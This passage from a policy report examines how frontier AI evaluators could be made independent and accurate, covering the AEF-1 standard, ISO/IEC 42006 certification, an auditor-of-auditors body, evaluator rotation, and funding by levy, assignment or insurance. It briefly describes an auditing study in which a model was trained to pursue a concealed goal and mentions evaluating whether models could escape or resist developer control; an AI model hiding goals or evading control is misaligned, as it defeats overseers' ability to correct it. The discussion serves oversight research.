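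Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025. They wrote it through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent, and comes with a checklist. Under the standard, the developer can't control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment can't depend on the results. The evaluator chooses its methods and discloses conflicts of interest, the limits on its access and any restrictions on what it could publish. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. SecureBio, which asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, states in every public report whether it took money.

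Evaluators that follow AEF-1 fill in the checklist themselves, so their compliance is self-declared. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who left a month earlier or are discussing a job there. One member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still correctly "No". METR apparently disclosed the talks elsewhere on the same page, though the checklist didn't require it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

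A different problem arises when an assessor has financial ties to a rival of the developer it assesses. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the company Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from doing the work. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a comparable tie can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by that tie.

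The loopholes in AEF-1 are real, but they show only what an evaluator could get away with. They aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in concluding that AEF-1 makes "clearly captured" evaluations look independent. Most of the loopholes would be easy to close, and a question about employment in the past four years would add only one line.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, added that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture, the largest user of Claude Code, seems to fail that condition at Anthropic. But the letter is no more binding than the checklist, and Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment the same month.

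### Certifying the management system

One part of AI, its management within companies, does have a complete accreditation chain. A company can have its system for managing AI certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. According to ISO/IEC (2025), it adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems and helps them show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. An ordinary national accreditor can then assess the certifier against it.

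The contents list includes conflicts of interest, staff competence, outsourcing, appeals, client records and the withdrawal of certificates. The annexes on how long an audit should take, with worked examples, fill about as many pages as the main text. A minimum audit length gives a certifier less room to undercut its rivals by skipping work, as Gujarat's auditors did.

ISO says the standard gives customers confidence that certified organisations meet the expectations in ISO/IEC 42001. That confidence shouldn't extend to Larkfield's filter. A company that only uses AI to sort invoices can get the same certificate as Larkfield. A certifier would check whether Larkfield had made someone responsible for the risk, assessed it and recorded its decisions. Larkfield could do all of that and still keep its certificate after deciding that six hours of effort counts as a determined attack.

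The chain is therefore useful for checking how a company is run, and its impartiality rules could apply to evaluators almost unchanged. But a frontier developer shouldn't be able to present the certificate as evidence that its model is safe.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body for frontier AI similar to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Policymakers would set up a non-profit that writes standards, accredits auditors, inspects their work and revokes the accreditation of bad ones. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries because it would compete with developers for staff. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members so that no single government captures the body, and many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

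Their rules for the auditors themselves are stricter than AEF-1:

- A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial interests.
- Lead auditors couldn't hold shares directly in the company they audit. Other team members would have to disclose theirs.
- People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- Audit firms would keep auditing strictly apart from consulting and other services.
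- No single client could provide too much of a firm's income.

The last rule is hard to apply in a field with so few clients. Other professions often consider a firm dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Even an evaluator that worked equally for all six signatories of the White House accord, and for nobody else, would get about 17% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either a higher limit or more work outside frontier AI. As an alternative to long cooling-off periods, they would also allow a developer's recent employee to do narrow technical work as a subcontractor, but not to lead the audit. The lead auditor might then be a figurehead for the subcontractor, though requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would partly address this.

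In the inspections Kalkar and colleagues describe, the oversight body would check a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew a credible complaint. If the body found a conclusion unsupported, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. The body wouldn't run evaluations itself, for much the same reason that European accreditors can't sell certificates.

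All this would probably take years to set up. A small group could start sooner by publishing reviews of evaluators' reports, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend, but it would have no power to demand the private evidence.

### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with detailed auditing standards, and a water laboratory's examiner knows how much lead is in the test sample, but nobody knows how many holes a frontier model's filter has or exactly how much the model could help with a biological weapon. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help clients define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time". Brown added that results from different firms are hard to compare when each devises its own test. If an accreditor approved evaluators for following today's methods, it might lock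 in bad methods and keep out newcomers with better ones.

There are at least three ways to measure accuracy anyway.

An accreditor can test evaluators by planting flaws in models and seeing who finds them. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams who didn't know the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result of such a test can therefore depend on an evaluator's access as well as its skill.

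An accreditor needs to plant a fair number of flaws to tell a good evaluator from a mediocre one. Suppose the good one finds 80% of them and the mediocre one 50%. With five planted flaws and a pass mark of four, the mediocre evaluator would pass 19% of the time and the good one would fail 26% of the time. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to about 6% and 9%. The accreditor should also include some models without a planted flaw, or an evaluator could pass by reporting a flaw in every model.

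Twenty two-week evaluations would keep a small firm busy for most of a year, so the accreditor would have to use shorter exercises or spread them out. It could use openly available models, which are some months behind the best, instead of asking developers for theirs. The exercises would still be limited to flaws that people think to plant, so an evaluator that scored 80% on them might do much worse on real flaws.

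In a **blind repeat evaluation**, the accreditor has a second team examine the same version of the model without seeing the first team's report. The first team doesn't know in advance which of its jobs will be repeated. Unlike a planted flaw, this tests the evaluator on actual client work. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits with equal access and measuring how often auditors agree.

Comparing two teams' findings can give an estimate of how many holes both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 holes and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it seems to find about 60% of holes. If its 12 holes are 60% of the total, there are about 20. The teams found 16 different holes between them, so about 4 remain.

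This calculation assumes that a hole one team finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy holes, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate of what remains will be too low. Using teams with different training and methods would reduce this error. If a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, repeating one in five at random would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit, which is a lot for an evaluator but very little for a frontier developer.

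An accreditor could also compare an evaluator's old reports with what happened afterwards. Evaluators would need to give numerical forecasts, such as a 5% chance that someone publishes a way past a filter within a month of release. If an evaluator gave that forecast for 40 filters and people published ways past 10 of them within a month, it was badly overconfident, because only about 2 should have failed. But UK AISI assessed only about 30 models in its first two years, so a smaller evaluator might need much longer to build up a record.

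If a developer fixes a flaw because an evaluator reported it, the warning would then look like a false alarm. The accreditor would therefore have to score only predictions about the version that the developer released. It would also need to hear about incidents, and developers have been slow to disclose some of them.

Attacks soon show whether an evaluator was right about filters and ordinary hacking. Catastrophic failures may produce no incidents to count until it is too late, so an accreditor would have to rely on repeat evaluations and on whether evaluators find deliberately planted flaws. An evaluator's good record on common failures would be only weak evidence of how well it assesses rare ones.

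## Rotation of evaluators

An evaluator that passes every accreditation test in its first year at Larkfield might have grown comfortable there by its fifth. The usual remedy is rotation, which can mean more than one rule.

- **Staff rotation** replaces the people in charge and keeps the firm. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must leave after five years and stay away for five. So must the partner who reviews the leader's work.
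- **Firm rotation** replaces the whole firm. Since 2016 the European Union has required it for listed companies, banks and insurers, normally after ten years, with a gap of four years before the old firm can return. Lead partners there must also change after seven years at most.
- **A cooling-off period** makes a tester wait before taking a job at a company whose models they tested.

Rotation makes a cooling-off period more necessary, because the end of a term is a convenient moment for Larkfield to offer a lenient tester a job. The limits have to apply to people as well as firms. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, notes that the European Commission worried about audit partners who leave a firm and take clients with them. In AI, the incoming evaluator might hire the outgoing one's lead tester, one of the few people who would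 already understand Larkfield's systems.

### The argument over term limits

An evaluator that cleared Larkfield's filter last year has a stake in that judgement, because reporting a flaw that was there all along would mean admitting that it missed the flaw before. A new evaluator has no earlier judgement to defend, and will probably try different attacks from the ones Larkfield may have learned to expect. Rotation also gives each evaluator a reason to be careful, because it knows that a different evaluator will soon review its work.

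A term limit also reduces what the evaluator can lose by being honest. In the earlier example, honesty cost Larkfield's evaluator $2 million on average, while the expected penalty for a false pass was $1 million. Under a single three-year term, the evaluator has only two more years of profit to lose after its first report, worth $760,000. A failing report has a 50% chance of losing that profit, so honesty costs $380,000 on average, which is less than the expected penalty for a false pass.

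Opponents reply that a new evaluator won't know which of Larkfield's logs are unreliable or which engineer to ask about them, and may miss things while it learns. Near the end of a term, an evaluator has little reason to learn anything new about the client. Every change also costs money and gives bidders a reason to seem agreeable. AI developers would also object that rotation would send people who know one developer's secrets to work at its rivals.

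Limiting Gujarat's pollution auditors to three years with the same plant didn't keep them honest. The plant also chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

### Changing the whole firm in Italy and the EU

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, which makes it the main place to study the rule. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms charged 16% less than normal in the first year, although they worked 17% more hours. They later raised their fees by more than the original discount. Audited earnings figures were of lower quality in a firm's first three years than later in its tenure. The paper concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

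The new firms may have done worse because they were still learning. But Italian clients could renew an auditor's three-year term twice, so the firms also wanted reappointment during those first three years. According to a summary from Bocconi University, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2014) found the best quality in the last term, when the client could no longer reappoint the firm. A firm should know its client fairly well by year four, so inexperience alone doesn't easily explain the lower quality in the second term. Both studies suggest that if an AI evaluator has a three-year term, the developer shouldn't be able to renew it.

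*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 annual audit reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. Auditors there must list the "key audit matters", the most important issues in the audit. The lists changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner from the same firm did. That makes sense, because a new partner inherits the firm's methods, its files and most of the old team.

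This is good evidence that a new firm looks in different places, but they may not be better places, since a longer or different list of risks may not include the more serious ones. The effect also appeared only in the year the firm changed.

### Changing the partner in America and China

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential data from the American audit regulator on 3,333 companies from 2008 to 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audit quality didn't decline over a partner's five years. There was little sign that new partners brought a useful fresh look, except that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change.

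The sample was large enough to detect quite small effects. But nobody in it could stay beyond five years, so the study provides no evidence about what happens after ten. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent a serious decline, or that inspections and lawsuits keep American auditors careful anyway.

They also found that audit firms work hard to smooth the handover between partners. New partners at smaller clients put in extra hours in their first year. At large clients, the successor seems to have "shadowed" the outgoing partner beforehand. The 431 changes of firm in the data were more disruptive, and the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit. But companies choose when to switch firms, and some switch because they are already in trouble.

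*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, found a more favourable result in China, using records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors get clients to make before publishing their accounts. Audits were better in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. We would expect the last-year improvement if partners tidy up their work before a successor arrives, and the first-year improvement fits a fresh look. However, CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors cast doubt on how well the Chinese rule works.

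### Factory auditors who had been there before

Inspecting a factory for blocked fire exits is more like evaluating a model than checking accounts is, at least in that someone has to examine the thing itself. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company carried out all the audits, mostly for the brands that bought the factories' goods.

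Teams reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, if any member had audited the factory before. The comparison is between audits of the same factory and adjusts for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories with fewer violations. But nobody repeated the audits, so some of the difference may be trivial violations that a more confident auditor reasonably left out.

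Other differences between audits mattered more. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, roughly three times the effect of a returning auditor. Replacing an expert who knows the site with a newcomer who lacks the training could easily make an audit worse.

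### Why the studies disagree

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Favourable and unfavourable findings were about equally common until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. Studies conflict even within Italy. Federsel describes one by Horton and colleagues that attributes the Italian system's benefits to changing the partner and finds that changing the firm adds nothing. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, notes that American and European regulators drew opposite conclusions about whether to require rotation of both partner and firm.

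The evidence on rotation is hard to interpret partly because nobody can observe audit quality directly. When a company corrects its old accounts after changing auditors, the new auditor may have caught an old mistake, which counts in favour of rotation. But a study that counts new errors might find more of them in the same year, because the auditor is still learning. Many studies also compare long relationships with short ones instead of examining the change itself, and clients sometimes end a relationship early because the auditor was too strict. The effect of rotation also depends on the legal setting, since there is less to fix where inspectors already catch careless auditors.

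The evidence for rotation is therefore weaker than the evidence against letting clients choose and pay their evaluators. It modestly supports changing the people in charge but doesn't settle whether changing the firm is worth the disruption.

### How many evaluators would rotation need?

Suppose six developers each need an evaluator for a three-year term, and an evaluator must wait three years before returning to the same developer. If each evaluator can handle two clients at once, three evaluators are enough in theory. They can swap clients every three years, ideally with two developers changing evaluators each year so that the evaluators aren't all new to their clients at once.

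A pool of three evaluators has no spare capacity. If one closes or loses its accreditation, two developers have no evaluator. If two have a conflict of interest with the same developer, only the third can work there, and no other evaluator can take over from it.

A single evaluator may not be competent in every field. If biology, cybersecurity and loss of control (whether a model could escape or resist its developer's control) each need separate specialists, the number of evaluators needed rises to nine.

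| Clients an evaluator may have at once | Needed in each field | Needed in three fields |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 18 |
| Two | 3 | 9 |
| Three or more | 2 | 6 |

The top row would apply if developers limited each embedded evaluator to one company at a time, as they have discussed. The number in the bottom row can't fall below two evaluators per field, however large the evaluators grow, because another evaluator has to take over during the gap.

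Brundage and colleagues named four specialised private evaluators in January 2026, well short of nine. SecureBio works on biology, Irregular on cybersecurity, and METR and Apollo mostly on loss of control. If SecureBio took two clients at a time, it could evaluate each of the six developers on biology for three years out of every nine. Accenture and Goodfire have since entered the field, but both have commercial ties to Anthropic.

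A small pool also undoes some of the financial benefit of a term limit. If a field has only two evaluators, each can expect to keep returning to Larkfield after three years away. After its first report, the evaluator in the example would have about $2.1 million to lose instead of $760,000. Honesty would cost it about $1.06 million on average, slightly more than the expected penalty, so the false pass would again be slightly more profitable. An evaluator with only two clients would also get about half its income from each.

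The openings guaranteed by rotation might attract new evaluators, or they might go to large consultancies that can afford to bid and provide the security. The EU hoped that rotating audit firms would help smaller ones, but *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* gives reasons to expect either outcome.

### Changing less than the whole firm

*Rotating only the staff* needs no new organisations. An evaluator with two clients needs two lead testers, who swap clients every three years after a few months of shadowing. The American evidence suggests that this causes little disruption. But rotating staff doesn't address the evaluator's own wish to keep Larkfield's fees or access, and the new lead may hesitate to contradict a colleague. Three years may also be too long for embedded testers. The factory auditors' reports differed after even one earlier visit, and an embedded tester sees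 the developer's staff every day.

A rotating *second reviewer* would read the evidence, question the testers and sign a separate opinion. Reviewers don't need their own laboratory, so they could come from universities or other evaluators, and one person could review several developers in a year. Gipper and colleagues found that American review partners spent fewer hours on an audit the longer they had been reviewing it, which is some reason to replace reviewers regularly. A reviewer can't discover the hole in Larkfield's filter from transcripts that contain no attacks through uploaded files, but a new one might ask why nobody tried such attacks.

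The most promising alternative is to pair a standing evaluator with a rotating one. The standing evaluator keeps its knowledge of the developer, while the rotating one spends perhaps six weeks a year repeating part of the work and testing something new. The EU allows a version of this for audits of company accounts. Member states can let an audit firm stay for up to 24 years if it shares the audit with another firm.

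With today's evaluators, METR could be the standing evaluator for three developers and Apollo for the other three, with each visiting the other's clients to check its work. Two organisations that check each other every year might become reluctant to criticise each other, as the big accounting firms were before Enron. A government tester such as UK AISI would sometimes be a better visitor, and in biology it might be the only one available. The visitor would need enough time and access, and the right to publish a disagreement, or the standing evaluator could ignore its findings.

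Whichever version a regulator chose, it should pay attention to early changes of evaluator. In the American data, partners who left early without an obvious reason, such as retirement or promotion, tended to leave after poor audits, so some firms were probably removing partners who had done badly. If Larkfield's evaluator leaves after one year of a three-year term, it may have done poor work, or it may have found something Larkfield didn't like. Larkfield and the evaluator should each have to explain the departure to the regulator separately.

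## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Rotation limits how long one evaluator can depend on Larkfield, but somebody still has to choose the next one and pay it. The two jobs can be separated, although the buyer of a service normally does both. For example, a restaurant can pay for its hygiene inspections through a licence fee without choosing the inspector, negotiating the price or cancelling the payment after a bad report.

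It makes sense for Larkfield to pay, since it creates the risk and profits from the model. The conflict of interest arises because whoever pays usually also chooses the evaluator and sets the fee. If Larkfield offers $100,000 for work that costs $300,000, even an evaluator chosen by a regulator will have to leave something out. Gujarat's experiment took both powers away from the plants by assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool.

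There are at least five ways to divide up these powers for frontier AI:

| Design | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted client payment | Developer | Developer | Developer and evaluator, within rules |
| Assignment | Developer | Regulator or neutral board | Evaluator, or the board if fees get out of hand |
| Pooled fund | All developers | Fund | Fund |
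| Insurance | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Insurer |
| Government testing | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Government | Legislature, through the agency's budget |

### The developer pays, under restrictions

The first design needs no new institution. Larkfield hires its own evaluator, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and no client may provide more than a certain share of the evaluator's income. Larkfield could also pay the whole fee to a neutral third party before testing starts, so that it couldn't withhold the last instalment in an argument about wording.

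A cap on the share of income from one client works indirectly, by ensuring that the evaluator has other business to lose if someone exposes a false report. It therefore does little good where exposure is unlikely. In the earlier example, the risk of losing Larkfield as a client meant that honesty cost the evaluator $2 million on average, and that sum is the same whether the firm has five clients or 500. A cap does keep an honest evaluator from going bankrupt when one client leaves. But Arthur Andersen would have met any plausible cap, since Enron provided less than 1% of its revenue.

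The best evidence for this design is that audits of American companies improved under PCAOB inspection while the companies still chose and paid their auditors. Restrictions on payment may therefore be tolerable if someone regularly inspects the work.

The main objection is that a fixed fee for this year's evaluation doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will be hired again next year. One reply is to guarantee the fees for a single term of several years, with no renewal. Larkfield would then have nothing to threaten the evaluator with after signing, although a reputation for leniency could still help an evaluator win the contract.

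### A regulator assigns the evaluator: South Korea

South Korea has tried several ways of matching auditors with companies. Until 1984, the accountants' professional body assigned auditors to companies. Critics thought the audits were poor because auditors had no incentive to improve. The government then let companies choose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on competition for clients. In 1991, the regulator began assigning auditors to selected companies, many of which had warning signs such as heavy debts or past violations.

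*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) describes how the regulator assigned auditors to companies. It ranked audit firms, mainly by size, and companies by their assets. It then gave the first company to the first firm, the second to the second, and so on. A company could hardly predict which auditor it would get.

Using data from 1993 to 2008, Bae and colleagues found no consistent improvement under assigned auditors. These auditors worked fewer hours, and the accounts contained larger discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgement, such as estimates of how many customers will fail to pay. An earlier study by Kim and Yi found smaller discretionary accruals under assigned auditors. That result changed when Bae and colleagues also compared each company's accounts under an assigned auditor with its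 accounts from years when it chose its own.

This is the most direct evidence against assignment, but it has weaknesses. Assignment usually lasted only a year or two, and about half the companies then kept the assigned auditor, so auditors still had a reason to please the client. The short assignments may not matter much, because the results were similar for assignments of more than three years, after which the auditor had to leave. Companies also often got an assigned auditor because they were in trouble, which can make their accounts worse whoever audits them. Bae and colleagues argue that this selection should have made an improvement easier to find, because troubled companies had the most reason to pressure their auditors, but either effect could be larger.

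The present system is broader. It followed a 5.7 trillion won (about $5 billion) accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding that the company's auditor missed. Under a law in force since November 2018, a listed or large company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. At one point more than half of listed companies had an assigned auditor, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"*.

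Studies of the new system are more favourable, but they don't agree. *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, by Kim and Kim, associates it with better reporting, judged mainly by whether companies' profits looked artificially smooth. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025), published in a Korean accounting journal, found that quality rose under assigned auditors, especially where they put in more effort, and fell when the assignment ended. However, assigned auditors did no better overall than freely chosen ones who had been with their clients for the same number of years. Part of the gain may therefore have come from having a new auditor or from the extra effort, rather than from the regulator's choice. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that a study the regulator commissioned from the Korean Accounting Association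 found no clear improvement from the whole package of reforms.

The costs of assignment are easier to see. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views* puts the average audit fee for a listed company at 125 million won in 2017 and 283 million in 2021. Assignment can't account for all of the increase, because the same reforms introduced standard audit hours and audits of companies' internal accounting controls, so some of the extra money paid for extra work. Still, companies want to abolish assignment. The Accounting Association has suggested a compromise that would let companies choose their own auditor for nine years instead of six, because it found no difference in audit quality between the two, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

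Six years would cover many generations of AI models. A better version for AI might let Larkfield choose the evaluator for two major releases and have a regulator choose for the third. The evaluators Larkfield picked would then know that the regulator's pick would soon test a closely related model.

### A plan to assign credit ratings

The Korean critics of 1984 had a point, because an evaluator who is assigned work automatically has less reason to please the client but also less reason to do the work well. An American plan to assign credit rating agencies included a remedy for this problem, but nobody put the plan into practice.

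The plan covered structured finance products, bonds built from pools of loans such as mortgages. Before the 2008 crisis the agencies gave many of these bonds their top rating, but later downgraded them, often to junk. By early 2007 rating such bonds reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024).

In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment, reprinted in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), that would have worked like this:

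1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets up a board. Investors have a majority of the seats, and bond issuers and rating agencies have at least one each.
2. An issuer that wants a first rating has to ask the board for one instead of going to an agency.
3. The board picks a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation. It can't take the issuer's preference into account.
4. The agency charges the issuer a reasonable fee. It may turn the job down, but it has to explain why in writing, and the SEC publishes the explanation.
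5. The board reviews each agency's accuracy at least once a year and can give more work to agencies that do well.

The fifth step gives agencies a reason to be accurate without letting issuers reward them for leniency. That step would be harder to apply to AI. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaulted, but a board for AI would have to judge evaluators by whether they find planted flaws and by repeating their evaluations.

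The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt this system unless it found a better one, but left the SEC some discretion over whether a rule was necessary. In December 2012, SEC staff compared assignment with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC never wrote the rule. A later draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, would have created a similar board and extended it to corporate bonds.

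The staff's study found that assigning raters could reduce the conflict of interest, but that issuers might still shop for ratings by paying for extra ones. Larkfield could likewise publish an assigned evaluator's bad report alongside three favourable ones it had paid for. The amendment would have partly remedied this by requiring an issuer that publicised a rating to state whether it was assigned. Banning extra evaluations would be worse, because Larkfield should have as many people as possible looking for holes in its filter, provided readers can tell which of them it chose.

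### A pooled fund or levy

An assigned evaluator that bills Larkfield directly may still face late payment and arguments over expenses. An evaluator paid from a pooled fund never has to ask Larkfield for money.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they say is similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an assessor, and choose, pay and rotate the assessors. It would also give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would provide the initial funding.

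The weak point is that the contributions appear to be voluntary. Larkfield couldn't punish an individual evaluator, but it could punish the fund by leaving, and the fund's managers would know that. Starting with the industry body's money would also give developers influence over the first set of rules. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying Accenture directly, so some developers might join willingly, but the ones that most need outside evaluation may be the least willing.

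Governments usually deal with this by making payment compulsory, as with the fee that funds the PCAOB. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million for a typical new drug application.

But a compulsory fee doesn't guarantee independence. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will review applications. Critics say this encourages officials to see drug companies as customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision was also funded by fees, and banks could choose it as their supervisor. A levy for AI would need to avoid both problems. The legislature could set the rate without bargaining over how the tests are done, and a developer shouldn't be able to escape the levy by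 moving to another authority.

#### What a levy might cost

Suppose there are six developers, and that:

- Each makes five major releases a year. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control evaluate each one, at $1 million per field. That comes to $15 million per developer.
- A second team repeats one evaluation in five, for another $3 million.
- Each developer also has a yearly audit of its management and security, costing $2 million.
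- Running the fund adds 10%.

The evaluations and audits cost $20 million per developer, or $120 million for all six, and administration brings the total to $132 million. If the six have combined AI revenue of $60 billion, a levy of 0.22% would cover this. Even if the evaluations and repeats cost five times as much, the levy would be about 1%.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that developers could easily afford the work. Deciding how to divide the bill is harder. If the largest developer has $25 billion in revenue and the smallest $2 billion, a levy of 0.22% of revenue would cost them $55 million and $4.4 million respectively. A flat charge of $22 million would take less than 0.1% of the largest developer's revenue but 1.1% of the smallest's.

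A levy on revenue would also miss a well-funded start-up that was training a dangerous model but had nothing to sell yet. Koivula and Tlaie's charge on capital spending might cover that company if it built its own data centre, but not if it rented computing power. A charge on the computing power used for training, whoever owned it, would cover both cases, but officials would need a reliable way to measure that computing power.

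Money alone wouldn't be enough, either. The example calls for 90 evaluations a year plus 18 repeats, while the government-funded UK AISI assessed about 30 models in its first two years. In its early years, a fund might have to spend more on training evaluators than on evaluations.

### Insurers pay because they bear the losses

An evaluator paid from a fund earns the same fee whether its report is right or wrong, unless someone checks, whereas an insurer that misjudges Larkfield's filter may have to pay for the damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that insurers should therefore take over verifying AI developers.

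Under Weil's proposal, the government would require Larkfield to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and would check that the insurer could pay. The insurer would evaluate Larkfield's models or hire a firm to do it, and base the premium on the results. It could make Larkfield fix the filter as a condition of cover. It would also reassess the risk after a big change, such as a new training run or a decision to let the public download a model. Larkfield could still shop around for an insurer, but one that was too lenient would risk its own money.

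Steam boilers are the classic precedent. In 1865 a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person. Koivula and Tlaie write that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV. (TÜV Rheinland, which missed the fraud at PIP, belongs to the same family of inspection bodies, but PIP paid it as a certifier.) Boilers suited insurers well because there were thousands of them, they exploded often enough for insurers to learn why, and one explosion rarely ruined an insurer.

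Insurance more widely has a mixed record of reducing harm. It can make people careless because someone else will pay (moral hazard), so it reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives examples of both outcomes. American drivers who agreed to let insurers monitor them became about 30% safer, but another study found that car insurance made drivers less careful. Trout works for an AI insurer, although the insurer didn't fund the paper.

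An insurer also wants to reduce its payouts, which isn't quite the same as reducing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers helped clients hire lawyers who hid damaging information. If an insurer's tester found the hole in Larkfield's filter, the insurer would want Larkfield to fix it but might prefer that nobody wrote it down. Trout proposes clearer and stricter liability, which would make it harder to save money through legal manoeuvres. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Without such a disclosure rule, insurance might improve Larkfield's behaviour but give the public no report.

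#### Losses too large to price

Suppose Larkfield has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing $100 million in ordinary damage, such as leaked customer data, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. Its insurer has $1 billion to pay claims. The ordinary damage would cost the insurer an average of $5 million a year. The catastrophe would cost society an average of $500 million a year, but only $1 million of that would fall on the insurer, because it can't lose more than its $1 billion. The premium would therefore reflect the full expected cost of the ordinary damage but only 0.2% of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

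Competition also does less to correct insurers' mistakes when losses are rare. Larkfield will probably buy the cheapest policy, and the cheapest insurer is often the one that most underestimates the risk. An insurer that made this mistake about data leaks would soon find out, but one that made it about a catastrophe could collect premiums for decades before anyone knew.

Weil concedes that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and would keep public oversight of those risks. The reply is that many precautions, such as better protection against theft of the model, reduce both ordinary claims and catastrophic risk. This is true of some precautions, but a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons might prevent very few ordinary claims.

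Trout wants nearly the opposite mandate, one that concentrates on catastrophes and leaves routine harms to the ordinary market. A single specialised insurer would cover the few big developers, ideally as a mutual they own together. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would want the mutual to inspect its rivals strictly. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned. A mutual would still have limited money, and its owners would share an interest in keeping standards affordable.

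Other proposals try to find more money:

- Trout (2024) suggested a government programme that would cover AI disasters and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would then have to do the pricing.
- Weil suggests making every developer pay part of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens, so the payout doesn't depend on whether an insurer survives.

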